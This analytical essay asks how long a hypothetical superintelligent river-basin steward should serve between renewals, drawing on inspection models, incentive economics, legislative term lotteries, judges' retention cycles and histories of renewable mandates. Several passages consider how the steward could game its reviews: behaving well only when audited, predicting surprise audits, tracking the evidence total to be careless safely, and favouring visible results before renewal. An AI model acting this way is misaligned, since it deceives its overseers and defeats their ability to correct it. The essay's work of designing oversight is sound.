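This equation has no neat solution, but a computer can solve it at once. With the earlier numbers, if harm doubles every four months, g is about 2.08, x is about 1.31, and the best term is about 7.6 months. If harm doubles every month, g is about 8.32, x is about 2.88, and the best term is about 4.2 months. Growth four times as fast shortens the best term by less than half, because a new error still starts small and a renewal still costs 1.

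But a term that is too long becomes far more costly. The table gives the yearly total in units of one renewal.

| Term | Steady harm | Harm doubles every four months | Harm doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 3.3 | 119 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 14 | about 240,000 |

If harm is steady, a term half as long as the best one and a term twice as long produce the same total loss. If harm doubles every month, halving the best term raises the total loss from 4.1 to 6.1, and doubling the term raises it to 14.5. Countries that suspect harm will grow but don't know how fast should therefore choose a term shorter than their best estimate of the ideal one.

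The figure of 240,000 is not a forecast, because real harm levels off once a river basin has nothing left to damage, and by then finding the error helps nobody. The model also assumes that a review ends the harm, which is wrong for irreversible damage such as a collapsed aquifer. The growth rates are invented too. People have measured how quickly some AI capabilities double, but nobody knows how fast a steward's errors would grow.

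### A faster steward with the same reviewers

Suppose everything the steward does runs s times faster, while a review still costs the same. Errors begin s times as often and each does harm s times as fast, so λh rises by a factor of s² and the best term, √(2c/(λh)), falls to 1/s of its old length. If harm also grows s times as fast, g² rises by the same factor as λh, so x stays the same and the best term again falls to 1/s. A tenfold speed-up shortens a one-year term to about five weeks and a 4.2-month term to less than two weeks. The countries also pay for ten times as many renewals.

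The cost of a renewal, c, might rise too. If people hold off on new projects for three months during a review, they give up more when projects move ten times as fast. If c also rose tenfold, the best term would fall only to about 3.8 months.

Five weeks is shorter than the three months that a review takes in the river-basin example. Suppose each review examines conduct up to the day it starts and takes R years to finish. Every error then runs for an extra R years, and the yearly total becomes

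c/T + λh(T/2 + R).

The extra cost, λhR, doesn't depend on T, so the review time doesn't change the best term, and no choice of term can remove the cost. (Kaio and Osaki add a fixed checking time to the machine model, and with these numbers it changes their best spacing by only about one percent.) At the original speed, a three-month review adds 0.5 a year to the earlier total of 2. After a tenfold speed-up, it adds 50. If the countries held three-month reviews back to back, the total would be 79 a year, nearly two thirds of it from harm done while reviewers were still working.

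Running several reviews at once doesn't help much. Overlapping teams could finish a review every five weeks, but that would reduce the total only from 79 to 70. Completing each review in one month at the same cost would reduce it to about 37. Slowing the steward down would also help. Once the best term is shorter than the time a review takes, speeding up reviews matters more than holding them more often.

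If harm grows, it keeps growing during the review, which shortens the best term. The right-hand side of the growth equation must then be divided by e^(gR). If harm doubles every month and a review takes three months, the best term falls from 4.2 months to 2.4, which is shorter than the review even without a speed-up.

### Reviews that miss errors

Suppose that each review finds a given error with probability p, whatever happened at earlier reviews. An error then runs for half a term before its first review and for a whole term after each review that misses it. On average 1/p − 1 reviews miss it, so its exposure time is

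T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

Kaio and Osaki's model for imperfect inspections contains the same factor. If each review finds one error in four, the factor is 3.5, and with the earlier numbers the best term falls from a year to about 4.5 months. Even with this shorter term, the average error would last 16 months.

The countries might do better to pay for more thorough reviews. The lowest yearly total is 5.3 with reviews that find one error in four. A review that found every error would be worth buying at up to seven times the price, at which point the countries would hold one every 2.6 years and the yearly total would again be 5.3. Poor reviews therefore justify shorter terms only if nobody can improve them at a reasonable cost.

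Missed errors are much more dangerous when an error's harm grows over time. Each review misses a fraction 1 − p of the existing errors, and the harm each of them is doing grows by a factor of e^(gT) before the next review. If (1 − p)e^(gT) is 1 or more, the expected harm from a single error is infinite in the model. If reviews find one error in four and harm doubles every four months, this happens when the term is longer than about seven weeks. The best term is then about five weeks, compared with 7.6 months if reviews find every error.

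All this assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching an error. Reviews of a steward would more likely share blind spots, because reviewers would use the same measures each time and the steward would know what they were. Suppose that reviews always catch the same quarter of errors and never catch the rest. More frequent reviews would then only catch that quarter sooner. Those errors do a quarter as much harm per year as all errors together, so the best term rises to two years. If reviews instead missed three errors in four by chance, the best term would be 4.5 months.

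A single review can't show whether a team missed errors by chance or because of a blind spot. The countries could have another team examine the same records. The new team should find a quarter of the errors the old team missed if the misses were chance, and none of them if the teams share a blind spot. The countries could also plant known errors in old records and count how many the reviewers find, though people can only plant errors they can imagine.

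A longer term may also make errors easier to see. For example, the effect of a wrong quota can take years to stand out from the effects of weather. Suppose a review finds a quarter of errors after a one-year term, half after two years and all after four. The average exposure time is then 3.5 years with a one-year term but only two years with a four-year term. Four years is the best term in this case, with a yearly total of 4.25, against 8 for a one-year term.

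This holds only if each review uses only evidence from its own term. Suppose reviewers keep well readings from earlier terms and can spot any error once it is, say, two years old. The exposure time is then two years plus half a term, and the best term is again one year. Good records let the countries vote often without judging the steward on too little evidence.

Some errors become apparent without a review, as when wells run dry. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses machines whose failures produce symptoms only after a delay, so that an inspection is useful only between the failure and its symptoms. If every error became apparent after a fixed delay shorter than the basic formula's best term, which is one year with these numbers, the countries would do better to wait for symptoms than to schedule reviews, provided that they could act at once. Scheduled reviews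 are therefore mainly useful for errors that can stay hidden for a long time.

### A steward that knows the date

Unlike a machine due for inspection, a steward would know its renewal date and might behave better as it approached. Economists call this problem moral hazard, which arises when people can't observe the effort they depend on. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask whether a regulator should inspect a firm on announced dates or at random.

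In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, and costly effort makes high quality more likely. The firm pays no fines, but it earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. An inspection costs the regulator something and publicly reveals the firm's true quality. The regulator commits in advance to a policy for timing its inspections.

The firm makes an effort only if the next inspection is likely to come soon, because it cares less about distant profits and the quality it builds today may be gone by the time of a distant inspection. With the values in one of the paper's numerical examples, the average of e^(−1.1t) must be at least 0.22 at every moment, where t is the time until the next inspection. If the time unit is a year, scheduled inspections can be at most 1.4 years apart, while random inspections that are equally likely at every moment need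 to come only every 3.2 years on average. A schedule needs more than twice as many inspections because it must motivate the firm even on the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, and it then gives more incentive than necessary for the rest of the interval.

Random inspections have a drawback if the regulator also wants to learn, because one that comes soon after the last probably reveals little new. When learning is the regulator's main concern, Varas and colleagues find that periodic reviews are best. When incentives and learning both matter, the best policy often starts with a quiet period after each inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects with some probability, and from then on inspections come at random at a constant rate.

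A steward that broadly tries to serve its mandate poses only a mild moral hazard problem, which favours scheduled reviews. But the paper also finds that random inspections are best when quality changes very quickly, and software could change its behaviour in seconds. If the steward could switch to its best behaviour the moment an auditor arrived, even a surprise audit would show only that behaviour, so auditors would have to examine past decisions instead of watching new ones.

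Other assumptions of the model fail for a steward. An inspection would not fully reveal the steward's quality, and the steward might predict a random audit from the auditors' travel bookings. Committing to random audits is also harder with only one steward. A regulator of many firms can promise to inspect a fixed share of them every year, and everyone can see whether it does. Nobody could tell from a handful of audits of one steward whether the countries were choosing the dates at random.

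The countries could renew the mandate on a fixed date that farmers and legislators know in advance, and hold surprise audits in between whose findings go into the next review. The audits would then provide most of the incentives, and the length of the term could depend more on learning and disruption.

Other models qualify the case for random timing. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) models an employer who inspects someone working on a long project and fires them if they are caught shirking. Random inspections are best if the work mainly prevents a breakdown, and periodic ones are best if it mainly brings a breakthrough closer. The model would therefore favor random inspections for a steward that keeps an aquifer from collapsing, and periodic ones for a steward looking for a cheaper way to desalinate water. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021)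 models an agent who can report its own breaches of the rules. Predictable, periodic inspections then achieve the greatest possible compliance, and the inspector suspends them while the agent is reporting a breach. A steward that reliably reported its own errors would therefore need fewer surprise inspections, though the countries would need some other way of knowing that its reports were complete.

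In Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), the employer chooses what kind of evidence to collect and when. The best monitoring watches for rare bad news that arrives at random and leads to immediate dismissal. Over time, the bad news becomes rarer and more precise, so a worker who has lasted is less likely to be dismissed. This supports relaxing reviews as a steward's record builds up. But in Wong's model the employer can dismiss a long-serving worker as easily as a new one. The countries might find a long-serving steward harder to dismiss, because their own hydrologists may have left by then.

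### Judging too often on noisy evidence

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that judging performance more often can weaken discipline. It models partners who work together repeatedly and can't observe each other's effort, only results that depend partly on luck. Making these partners more patient helps them cooperate, but if they are already patient, letting them change their behaviour more often or giving them reports sooner makes cooperation harder. If they could see each other's effort perfectly, all three changes would have the same effect.

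As an invented example, suppose that a well-run basin has a 10 percent chance of a serious complaint in any month, and a badly run one has a 30 percent chance. If the countries review the steward once a year and dismiss it when four or more months had complaints, they dismiss 2.6 percent of good stewards and 51 percent of bad ones. If they instead judge each month on that month's evidence alone, and still want to dismiss only 2.6 percent of good stewards over a year, they can dismiss the steward after only about one complaint in 46, chosen by lot. They then dismiss just 7.5 percent of bad stewards over a year. The threat of dismissal is weak under monthly review because a single month provides too little evidence to justify dismissing anyone.

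Monthly reviewers could do as well as annual ones by keeping a running total, but the steward could keep the same total. After nine clean months, it would know it could be careless for the remaining three without risk. If it couldn't see the total, the same threat would keep it careful all year, so the countries might collect evidence constantly and withhold the verdict until the renewal date. This would probably not work for long against a superintelligence, which could take readings from the same wells and work out the total.

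The result covers partners who slack deliberately, but not honest mistakes that keep doing harm until somebody finds them. An error in the aquifer model does not correct itself while the countries wait for enough evidence to judge the steward fairly. Noisy evidence favors judging less often, while growing harm favors checking more often. The countries can do both if they have auditors correct errors as they find them and leave the question of dismissal until renewal.

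### Terms for elected governments

Economists have also modelled term length directly, though only for human politicians. *Information, polarization and term length in democracy* (Schultz 2008) models left and right parties that know more than voters about what policies will do. Short terms make the government more accountable, but a government that wants re-election also distorts its policies to manipulate swing voters' beliefs in favour of its own ideology. Swing voters do best with short terms when uncertainty is high and the parties are not very far apart. Long terms become more attractive to them if politicians learn in office. Partisan voters always prefer long terms.

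A steward would know far more than voters, so it could distort their beliefs much more effectively if it wanted to. The government in Schultz's model does this because it has an ideology to promote. A steward without an ideology might still choose policies that looked good at renewal, and the countries would then face the same tradeoff between accountability and distortion. But Schultz's model has an opposition party ready to take over, and the countries' ministries might not be ready to do so.

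*The Optimal Length of Political Terms* (Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada, 2020) models the losses from changing governments and leaves out manipulation. Two parties with fixed and opposed positions compete for office, and voters' preferences shift over time. Each change of policy imposes a loss on everyone. Random setbacks permanently lower officeholders' quality, so the average incumbent gets worse the longer they stay. If policy changes cause no loss, the best term is as short as possible. If they do cause losses but quality and preferences never change, the best term is infinite.

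With both kinds of cost, the tradeoff is much like the one in the inspection formula. Short terms let voters remove a declining incumbent sooner but bring more frequent changes of policy. The decisive voter ignores some of the costs that a change imposes on others, so parties replace each other in office too often. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that voters are often better off committing to a longer term. They find that the best term is longer when the parties are further apart and shorter when candidates have had less scrutiny, because untested politicians are more likely to turn out badly.

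Replacing the steward with human ministries could change policy enormously, which favours a long term, but the steward would also be the least tested officeholder in history, which favours a short one. The model can't show which matters more, because it assumes that voters see each decline in an incumbent's quality when it happens and need only wait for an election to act on it. With a steward, the countries may not know that anything is wrong until a review finds it, in which case a longer term would also delay the discovery.

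Another assumption is that whoever designs the constitution sets the term. Gersbach and Schichl's *Competing with Term Length* lets candidates propose their own. Voters can judge an incumbent's ability but are less sure about a challenger's, so strong incumbents may prefer long terms, while weaker incumbents and challengers may prefer short ones. Countries negotiating with a steward should be careful about treating the term it requests as a sign of its ability. Any steward could work out which request would impress them, and they would be much less able than the voters in the model to judge its ability.

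Barring a government from renewal could also remove the pressure to win it. Smart and Sturm (2013), in *Term limits and electoral accountability*, show that limiting re-election can make politicians act more truthfully, since they have less reason to please voters, and can help voters pick out the good ones. The countries might therefore give a steward one long term and then appoint a different system. But a politician who leaves office gives up the power for good, whereas a steward might be replaced by a later version of the same system. The old version might then still care who got the job, and would have the same reason as before to leave a record that looked good.

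## Natural experiments on the terms of human officials

The models of elected governments assume that officials behave differently when their terms are longer. Comparing countries is a poor test of this because countries, like Madison's colonies and parliaments, differ in much besides the length of their officials' terms. They may also have chosen those terms because of the other differences.

A few legislatures have accidentally provided a better test. When a constitution staggers members' terms but every seat in a chamber comes up for election at once, some members must serve a shorter first term. Several chambers have chosen those members by lottery, so apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in how long they have before facing the voters again.

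### Two lotteries in Argentina

In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), Dal Bó and Rossi studied two of these lotteries in the Argentine Congress. When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the Chamber of Deputies at once. Deputies normally serve four years and half the seats come up every two, so half of the first intake could serve only two years. Each party's delegation from each province divided its members evenly between two groups of 127. According to an early draft of the paper, officials drew one of two balls from a drum in a public session on 20 January 1984 to decide which group would serve four years and which would serve two.

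One draw therefore set the terms of 254 people, and an uneven division could have biased the comparison. But when the delegations divided their members, they didn't know which group would get the longer term. The two groups showed no significant differences in age, education, experience or distance from the capital, and had behaved alike in the weeks before the draw.

Both groups served together for the next two years. *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) compares the 246 deputies who stayed for the whole period. The table shows their yearly averages.

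| Measure | Two-year term | Four-year term |
|---|---|---|
| Floor sessions attended | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| Committee sessions attended | 50.9% | 56.5% |
| Committee bills signed | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Floor speeches | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Bills introduced | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Own bills passed | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Deputies with four-year terms did more than those with two-year terms on all six measures. The gaps in attendance and bills passed are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps in speeches and bills introduced could be. Four-year deputies passed twice as many bills, though the increase was only about 15 bills a year for every hundred deputies. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary of the research, also reports that they scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a combined index of effort. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical four-year deputy scored higher than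 about 58 percent of two-year deputies.

The other lottery, held in December 2001 after a constitutional reform had put the whole Senate up for election, gave the 71 senators terms of two, four or six years. Over the next two years, senators with four- or six-year terms introduced 49 percent more bills than those with two-year terms. They also attended slightly more sessions and had more bills passed, but chance could explain both differences. On the combined index, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher.

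### Campaigning or a longer payoff

These results contradict the best-known theories. In models by Robert Barro and John Ferejohn, politicians who face voters more often work harder and take less for themselves. Dal Bó and Rossi considered whether disappointment at drawing the short term explained the gap, but disappointment should fade within a few months, and the gap lasted longer.

They then tested two other explanations. Deputies with two-year terms might have spent working time on campaigning, or they might have seen less reason to do work whose benefits come late.

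If campaigning were the cause, the gap should have widened in the second year, as the election approached, and been larger for deputies from distant provinces, who had to travel home to campaign. The gap did widen in the second year for the two committee measures, but not for the other four, and distance had no consistent effect. However, legislators told Dal Bó and Rossi that Argentine parties campaign as teams, so deputies with two years left may have lost nearly as much time as those who were standing, which weakens the test.

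In their first two years, senators with six-year terms introduced 81 percent more bills than senators with four-year terms and had 64 percent more passed. Neither group had a campaign to run in that period, so lost campaign time can't explain the difference. The exact percentages are shaky because the comparison included only 44 senators.

Dal Bó and Rossi call the other explanation an investment logic. The average bill took 327 days to pass, not counting drafting, and only a quarter of the deputies won re-election. So a deputy with two years might reasonably decide not to close a law practice, buy a flat near Congress or master the details of a long border dispute with Chile. If this were the reason for the gap, the draw should have had less effect on deputies who expected to be re-elected.

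Dal Bó and Rossi counted deputies in the upper half of their party's provincial list as relatively safe. A four-year term raised committee attendance by less than two percentage points among these deputies and by 12 points among the others. Floor attendance and bills passed showed the same pattern.

They also tested something close to Madison's argument that legislators need time to learn. If long terms helped mainly by letting members learn the work, newcomers should have benefited most. In the Senate, long terms seemed to help experienced members about as much, but a test with 65 senators could easily miss a moderate difference.

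Only some of this would apply to the river-basin steward, which would not have to attend rallies or close a law practice. If it broadly tried to serve its mandate, it could start a ten-year project in the last month of its term without minding who got the credit. But the farmers and ministries who depend on its quotas would be in much the same position as the deputy thinking about a flat, because a short term makes it less worthwhile to buy new pumps or retrain staff.

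### Lotteries in three American states

*Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik 2016) studies recurring lotteries over term length. When Arkansas, Texas and Illinois redraw their electoral districts, they put every state senate seat up for election and assign two-year or four-year terms by lottery. Arkansas and Texas draw for individual seats after the election, while Illinois draws for three fixed groups of districts beforehand. Three groups are too few for a reliable test, so Titiunik had to assume that Illinois had sorted its districts into groups as if at random.

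She compared senators over the two years after each lottery. In the table, the figure for two-year terms comes first.

| Senate | Senators | Votes missed | Bills introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 31 | 4.5% and 2.4% | 50.2 and 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 31 | 2.9% and 1.1% | 60.1 and 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 35 | 3.1% and 3.7% | 20.6 and 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 59 | 11.1% and 10.7% | 80.0 and 67.6 |

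Texas senators with two-year terms missed about twice as many votes as their colleagues, and Arkansas senators with two-year terms introduced a third fewer bills. Both differences are statistically significant. The difference in bills introduced in Texas in 2003 is borderline significant, and none of the differences in Illinois is significant.

The 1993 Texas session opened in January, but the lottery for term lengths didn't take place until 25 March, so senators' attendance can be compared before and after it. Before the lottery, the senators who would draw two-year terms missed 2.1 percent of votes and the others missed 2.6 percent. Afterwards, the two groups missed 4.5 and 2.7 percent. Because these were the same people in the same session, the short term probably caused the increase among those who drew it.

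Titiunik is less sure than Dal Bó and Rossi about the reason. In Illinois, senators with two-year terms raised far more campaign money than their colleagues, but only in the six months before their election. The Texas and Arkansas legislatures met in the first months after the election, long before that period, so fundraising is an unlikely cause. Senators who would soon face the voters might still have spent time on trips home and public appearances, or avoided controversial positions by not voting. She tentatively suggests that Illinois shows no effect because its senators work full time and have more staff, whereas the other two legislatures held regular sessions only every other year.

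Short terms are supposed to keep representatives close to the people who elect them. Titiunik ranked senators from liberal to conservative by their votes, ranked their districts in a similar way, and measured how far each senator's rank was from the district's. Senators with two-year terms were not significantly closer to their districts in any of the sessions. But the samples were so small that she could reliably detect only large differences, so she might have missed a modest gain in responsiveness.

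### What the lotteries leave out

None of these measures shows whether anyone governed well. In Argentina, Domingo Purita introduced 123 bills, of which one passed, while Jesús Rodríguez introduced one bill, which passed. Dal Bó and Rossi use the pair to show that legislators work in different ways, but the example also shows that a count of bills is a poor measure of the quality of the laws. A superintelligence would hardly lack effort. People deciding on its term would want to know whether a longer one led to safer or wiser decisions, which attendance records don't measure.

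The lotteries also can't measure the added harm from keeping a bad official in office longer, because the comparisons cover only the period when both groups were in office. A terrible deputy with a four-year term would have kept doing harm in the third and fourth years, after the measurements stopped.

They also compare only terms of two, four and six years, so they can't show what happens at one year or at ten. Dal Bó and Rossi warn that performance may not keep improving as terms get longer.

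Titiunik notes that the lotteries gave members of the same chamber terms of different lengths. If everybody had a longer term, members might bargain with one another differently, and the total amount of work might not rise. She looked for signs of such bargaining in the Texas data and found none. The problem is smaller for a steward because it would have no colleagues to share the work with, but that also leaves nobody to compare it with.

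### Judges who know the date

The lotteries show how officials behave with more or less time ahead of them. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) follows trial judges in Pennsylvania through a single long term to see how their behaviour changes as a renewal approaches. These judges win their first term in a contested election. Every ten years after that, voters decide whether to keep them in office in a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. Of the human offices considered here, this one is closest to a renewable mandate.

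Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. Sentences were significantly longer the closer the judge was to a retention vote. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to this effect, an average of 30 to 45 days per case. Judges in the same district face their votes in different years, so a general rise in severity over the decade is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, the timing of each judge's vote was not randomly assigned.

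Their explanation depends on what voters can see:

1. Voters know almost nothing about what judges do, so one publicised case can decide how they vote. A Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.
2. A sentence that is too short is much easier to notice than one that is too long. If a convict commits another crime soon after release, newspapers report it, and victims' families and police groups have reason to complain. Nearly every convict claims that the sentence was too harsh, so that complaint carries little weight.
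3. Judges care more about keeping their jobs as the vote gets closer.
4. They therefore become harsher towards the end of the term, whether they began as lenient judges or severe ones.

After further tests, Huber and Gordon concluded that their own account fitted better than a simpler one, in which judges are more lenient than their voters and move towards them before a vote. Researchers have since found similar cycles in Washington, Kansas and North Carolina, but the results across other states are mixed. In Virginia, where judges don't face elections, sentences show no significant cycle.

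This kind of pressure could well affect a steward, because it can arise without campaigning or a career, as long as there is a known review date, reviewers see some mistakes more easily than others, and the official wants to be renewed. In the river basin, a failed harvest is easier to see than a slowly sinking aquifer, so a steward that wanted to pass its review would have a reason to allow too much pumping near the end of its term. The behavior of human judges can't show how strong this pressure would be on a machine, and tests of present AI models are more direct evidence.

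Huber and Gordon also explain why easy renewals reveal little. Pennsylvania's judges almost always keep their posts, which could mean that they feel safe enough to ignore the voters or that they please the voters so well that nobody objects. Likewise, if the countries renewed their steward five times without a serious dispute, they couldn't tell from the renewals alone whether it was ignoring them or pleasing them.

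An experiment by Roberts and Edwards (1989) suggests one possible remedy. Almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer thought the sentence too lenient after reading a more detailed account of the court proceedings. If the legislators who vote on renewal read the steward's reasons and the well data, and not just reports of failed crops, the steward would have less to gain from avoiding the visible mistake. This would require legislators to have time to read the reasons and data.

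### Trade votes and budgets

Legislators also seem to change their positions when an election is near. In *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi studied congressional votes on all the major US trade bills since the early 1970s. Senators, who serve six years, were more likely to support freer trade than House members, who serve two. But the difference disappeared for senators who were up for election at the same time as the House. In this case the longer term seems to have mattered only while the election was still distant.

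This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because senators elected in different years also took office under different political conditions. Dal Bó and Rossi make this objection to the method in general. They also report that most researchers think electoral pressure has little effect on votes in Congress, so trade votes may be unusual.

Governments are similarly tempted to raise spending or cut taxes shortly before an election, a pattern economists call a political budget cycle. An incumbent can appear more competent than he is by spending on things voters notice at once and postponing investment whose benefits come later. The size of these cycles is hard to estimate because researchers can look for them in spending, taxes or deficits, in national or local budgets, and over many different periods, and a study that finds a cycle is easier to publish than one that doesn't. The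 average published estimate therefore probably exaggerates the effect, and it would be rash to use such an estimate to predict how much a steward would distort its own budget.

The evidence on judges and trade votes is still relevant to the length of the term, because it suggests that distortion is concentrated near the end of a term. Suppose a steward favours visible results for one year before each renewal. On a one-year term it would do so all the time, on a two-year term half the time, and on a ten-year term a tenth of the time. This favours longer terms, but only if a steward with more years at stake doesn't distort its decisions more, or start earlier. Pennsylvania's judges had ten-year terms, and they still gave longer sentences as the vote approached.

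## Histories of mandates that had to be renewed

Pennsylvania's voters almost never removed a judge, so their votes show little about what happens when people seriously consider ending a power they have granted. Five other mandates show more. A Roman dictator served for six months at most. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members had to decide its future. The BBC's charter runs for about ten years, and the United Nations' permission to send aid into Syria ran for six or twelve months at a time. The American surveillance power known as Section 702 has had terms of between a few months and six years.

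These cases can show how an end date works in practice, but not which length is best. Nobody assigned the terms at random, and the five cases differ in almost everything, so the effect of length can't be isolated. They are well documented largely because people fought over the end date. Many licences, charters and programmes come up for renewal every year and pass without notice, so these five probably make renewal look more contentious than it usually is.

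### Six months for a Roman dictator

In an emergency, one of Rome's two consuls could name a dictator for a stated task, usually at the Senate's request, and both consuls then served under him. Many early dictators fought a war. Others put down unrest, ran elections while the consuls were away with their armies, or hammered a ritual nail into a temple wall to end a plague. Romans expected a dictator to resign as soon as he had done the job, and he had to leave after six months even if he hadn't. The usual explanation for the six-month limit is that armies fought only in the warmer half of the year. The historian Livy tells how Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC to rescue a surrounded army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Much of Livy's early history is legend, but the story shows what later Romans thought the office was for.

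A Roman dictator's term lasted as long as his task, up to six months, and was not renewed. The next emergency required a new dictator, so nobody had to find the votes to remove the old one, and he had no reason to seek approval near the end of his term.

Rome appointed its last ordinary dictator in 202 BC. A dictator's six-month term suited a war a few days' march away, but by then Rome had armies in Spain and Africa, and the Senate could extend a general's existing command for another year as often as it liked. The six-month limit was probably only one reason Rome stopped appointing dictators. Still, strictly limiting one office did not keep commands short once another office, with easy renewals, could do the same job.

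The long commands produced armies that depended on their generals for pay and land, and two of those generals broke the limit. Sulla took Rome by force in 82 BC, and a new law made him dictator, with no end date, to write laws and settle the state. He resigned voluntarily within about three years. Julius Caesar held a five-year command in Gaul and then received five more years. As the end approached, his enemies in the Senate wanted him back in Rome as a private citizen they could prosecute. Instead, he marched into Italy with his army in January 49 BC. He became dictator that year for eleven days, in 48 BC for a year, in 46 BC for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony then carried a law abolishing the office.

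Caesar's terms lengthened because his power had already grown, so his case is not a clear warning against long terms. By the time the Senate voted him a ten-year term, it could no longer hold him to a shorter one. Madison's worry about who can change the term applies strongly here. The six-month limit worked while soldiers went home after a campaign and the ordinary magistrates could run Rome without a dictator, and it stopped working when neither was true.

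Caesar's command in Gaul also shows that an end date can be dangerous if the holder stands to lose everything when it arrives. A steward that broadly tried to serve its mandate would not have that fear, but companies and officials whose fortunes depended on the steward might, and they could fight to keep it in office even if it was ready to leave.

### Twenty-five years, then no end date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep such weapons for the time being, and every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all members promised to share civil nuclear technology.

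The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their versions of August 1967 had no end date. Governments such as Italy's and West Germany's objected to renouncing nuclear weapons forever when nobody could foresee how alliances or technology would change. The two powers settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the treaty's members, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty took effect in March 1970, so the conference met in New York in April and May 1995.

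In 1995, Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for repeated terms of 25 years, which would have put the next decision in 2020. Canada meanwhile collected signatures for an indefinite extension from more than a hundred states, already a majority. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

In return for giving up the treaty's end date, the states without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, a commitment to conclude a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, a commitment to start talks on banning the production of bomb material, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. States finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The talks on bomb material have produced no treaty, and the Middle East has no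 such zone.

They also gained permanent promises from their neighbours. For a government mainly worried about a rival next door, this was probably worth more than a vote in 2020.

The states without nuclear weapons gave up a recurring chance to refuse renewal. If the treaty had ended, the five nuclear-weapon states would still have had their weapons, while everyone else would have lost the protection of their neighbours' promises not to build them. The states with the strongest grievance would have suffered most from carrying out their threat to refuse, and the five knew it. That threat might have become more or less credible by 2020, but there is no way to find out.

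The later record is inconclusive. Members failed to agree on a final declaration at two of the four reviews before 1995 and at three of the five held between 2000 and 2022, which is not a clear decline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than half since 1995, but mostly because the Cold War ended. Members can still leave at three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, but one state leaving puts much less pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states than a date when all members must decide together whether to extend the treaty.

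River-basin countries might face a similar bargain if supporters of a steward offered better data and stricter auditing in exchange for a permanent mandate. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reason to insist on receiving the data and auditing first. When the treaty became permanent in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons received promises but gave up the chance to make future renewals depend on whether those promises were kept.

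### Whether the BBC should have an expiry date

The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) exists under a royal charter, through which the government sets its mission and governance. Since 1927, governments have issued a new charter roughly every ten years. If they don't agree on a new one in time, the BBC ceases to exist and the culture secretary can dispose of its assets, according to Seenit's *Nandy says government considering multiple options for BBC funding mix*.

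The BBC's present charter began on 1 January 2017 and runs for eleven years. Ministers chose eleven years rather than ten to separate charter reviews from the political cycle (UK government, 2016). IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter on European broadcasting, explained that Britain then had fixed five-year parliaments, so ten-year charters would have come up for renewal at the same point in every second parliament, whereas the renewal of eleven-year charters would fall a year later in the cycle each time.

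The BBC's current charter was given an eleven-year term, ending in 2027, to keep its renewal away from general elections expected in 2020 and 2025. Britain instead held elections in 2017, 2019 and 2024, and Parliament repealed fixed terms in 2022. The charter still expires well away from an election, since the next is due by 2029, but a ten-year charter ending in 2026 would have done about as well. Anyone who sets a steward's term to avoid elections should expect election dates to change.

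Eleven years is a long time between serious examinations, so the government added a mid-term review to the BBC's charter. Karen Bradley, then culture secretary, promised that it would be a "health check" and not another charter review in all but name. Parallel Parliament's *Broadcasting Debate* (2016) records her reading out the article that barred the review from considering the BBC's mission, its public purposes or the licence fee, the household charge that funds it. Ministers published the results in January 2024, seven years into the term. The most disputed questions therefore came up for review only once in the eleven years.

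Full reviews of the BBC's charter are slow, and much deeper than anything else in these five cases. In the last one, the government published a consultation paper in July 2015 and its own proposals in May 2016, and the new charter took effect in January 2017, about 18 months after the start. More than 190,000 people contributed, and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *A BBC for the future* also drew on a public opinion study and an independent governance review by a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. But not everything was open to review, because ministers had settled the main points of the BBC's funding with its managers days before the consultation began. The BBC still pays for the free licences for over-75s that it took on in that deal.

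The current review of the BBC's charter began on 16 December 2025 with the UK government's consultation paper *Britain's Story* (2025). The consultation has drawn over 120,000 responses. Officials planned to complete their proposals by the end of 2026 and need a new charter in force when the old one expires on 31 December 2027. Around the start of December 2026, The Business Times' *Viewers of UK streaming services including Netflix, Amazon to pay BBC licence* described press reports of a plan to charge viewers of streaming services, but the government had not yet published its proposals.

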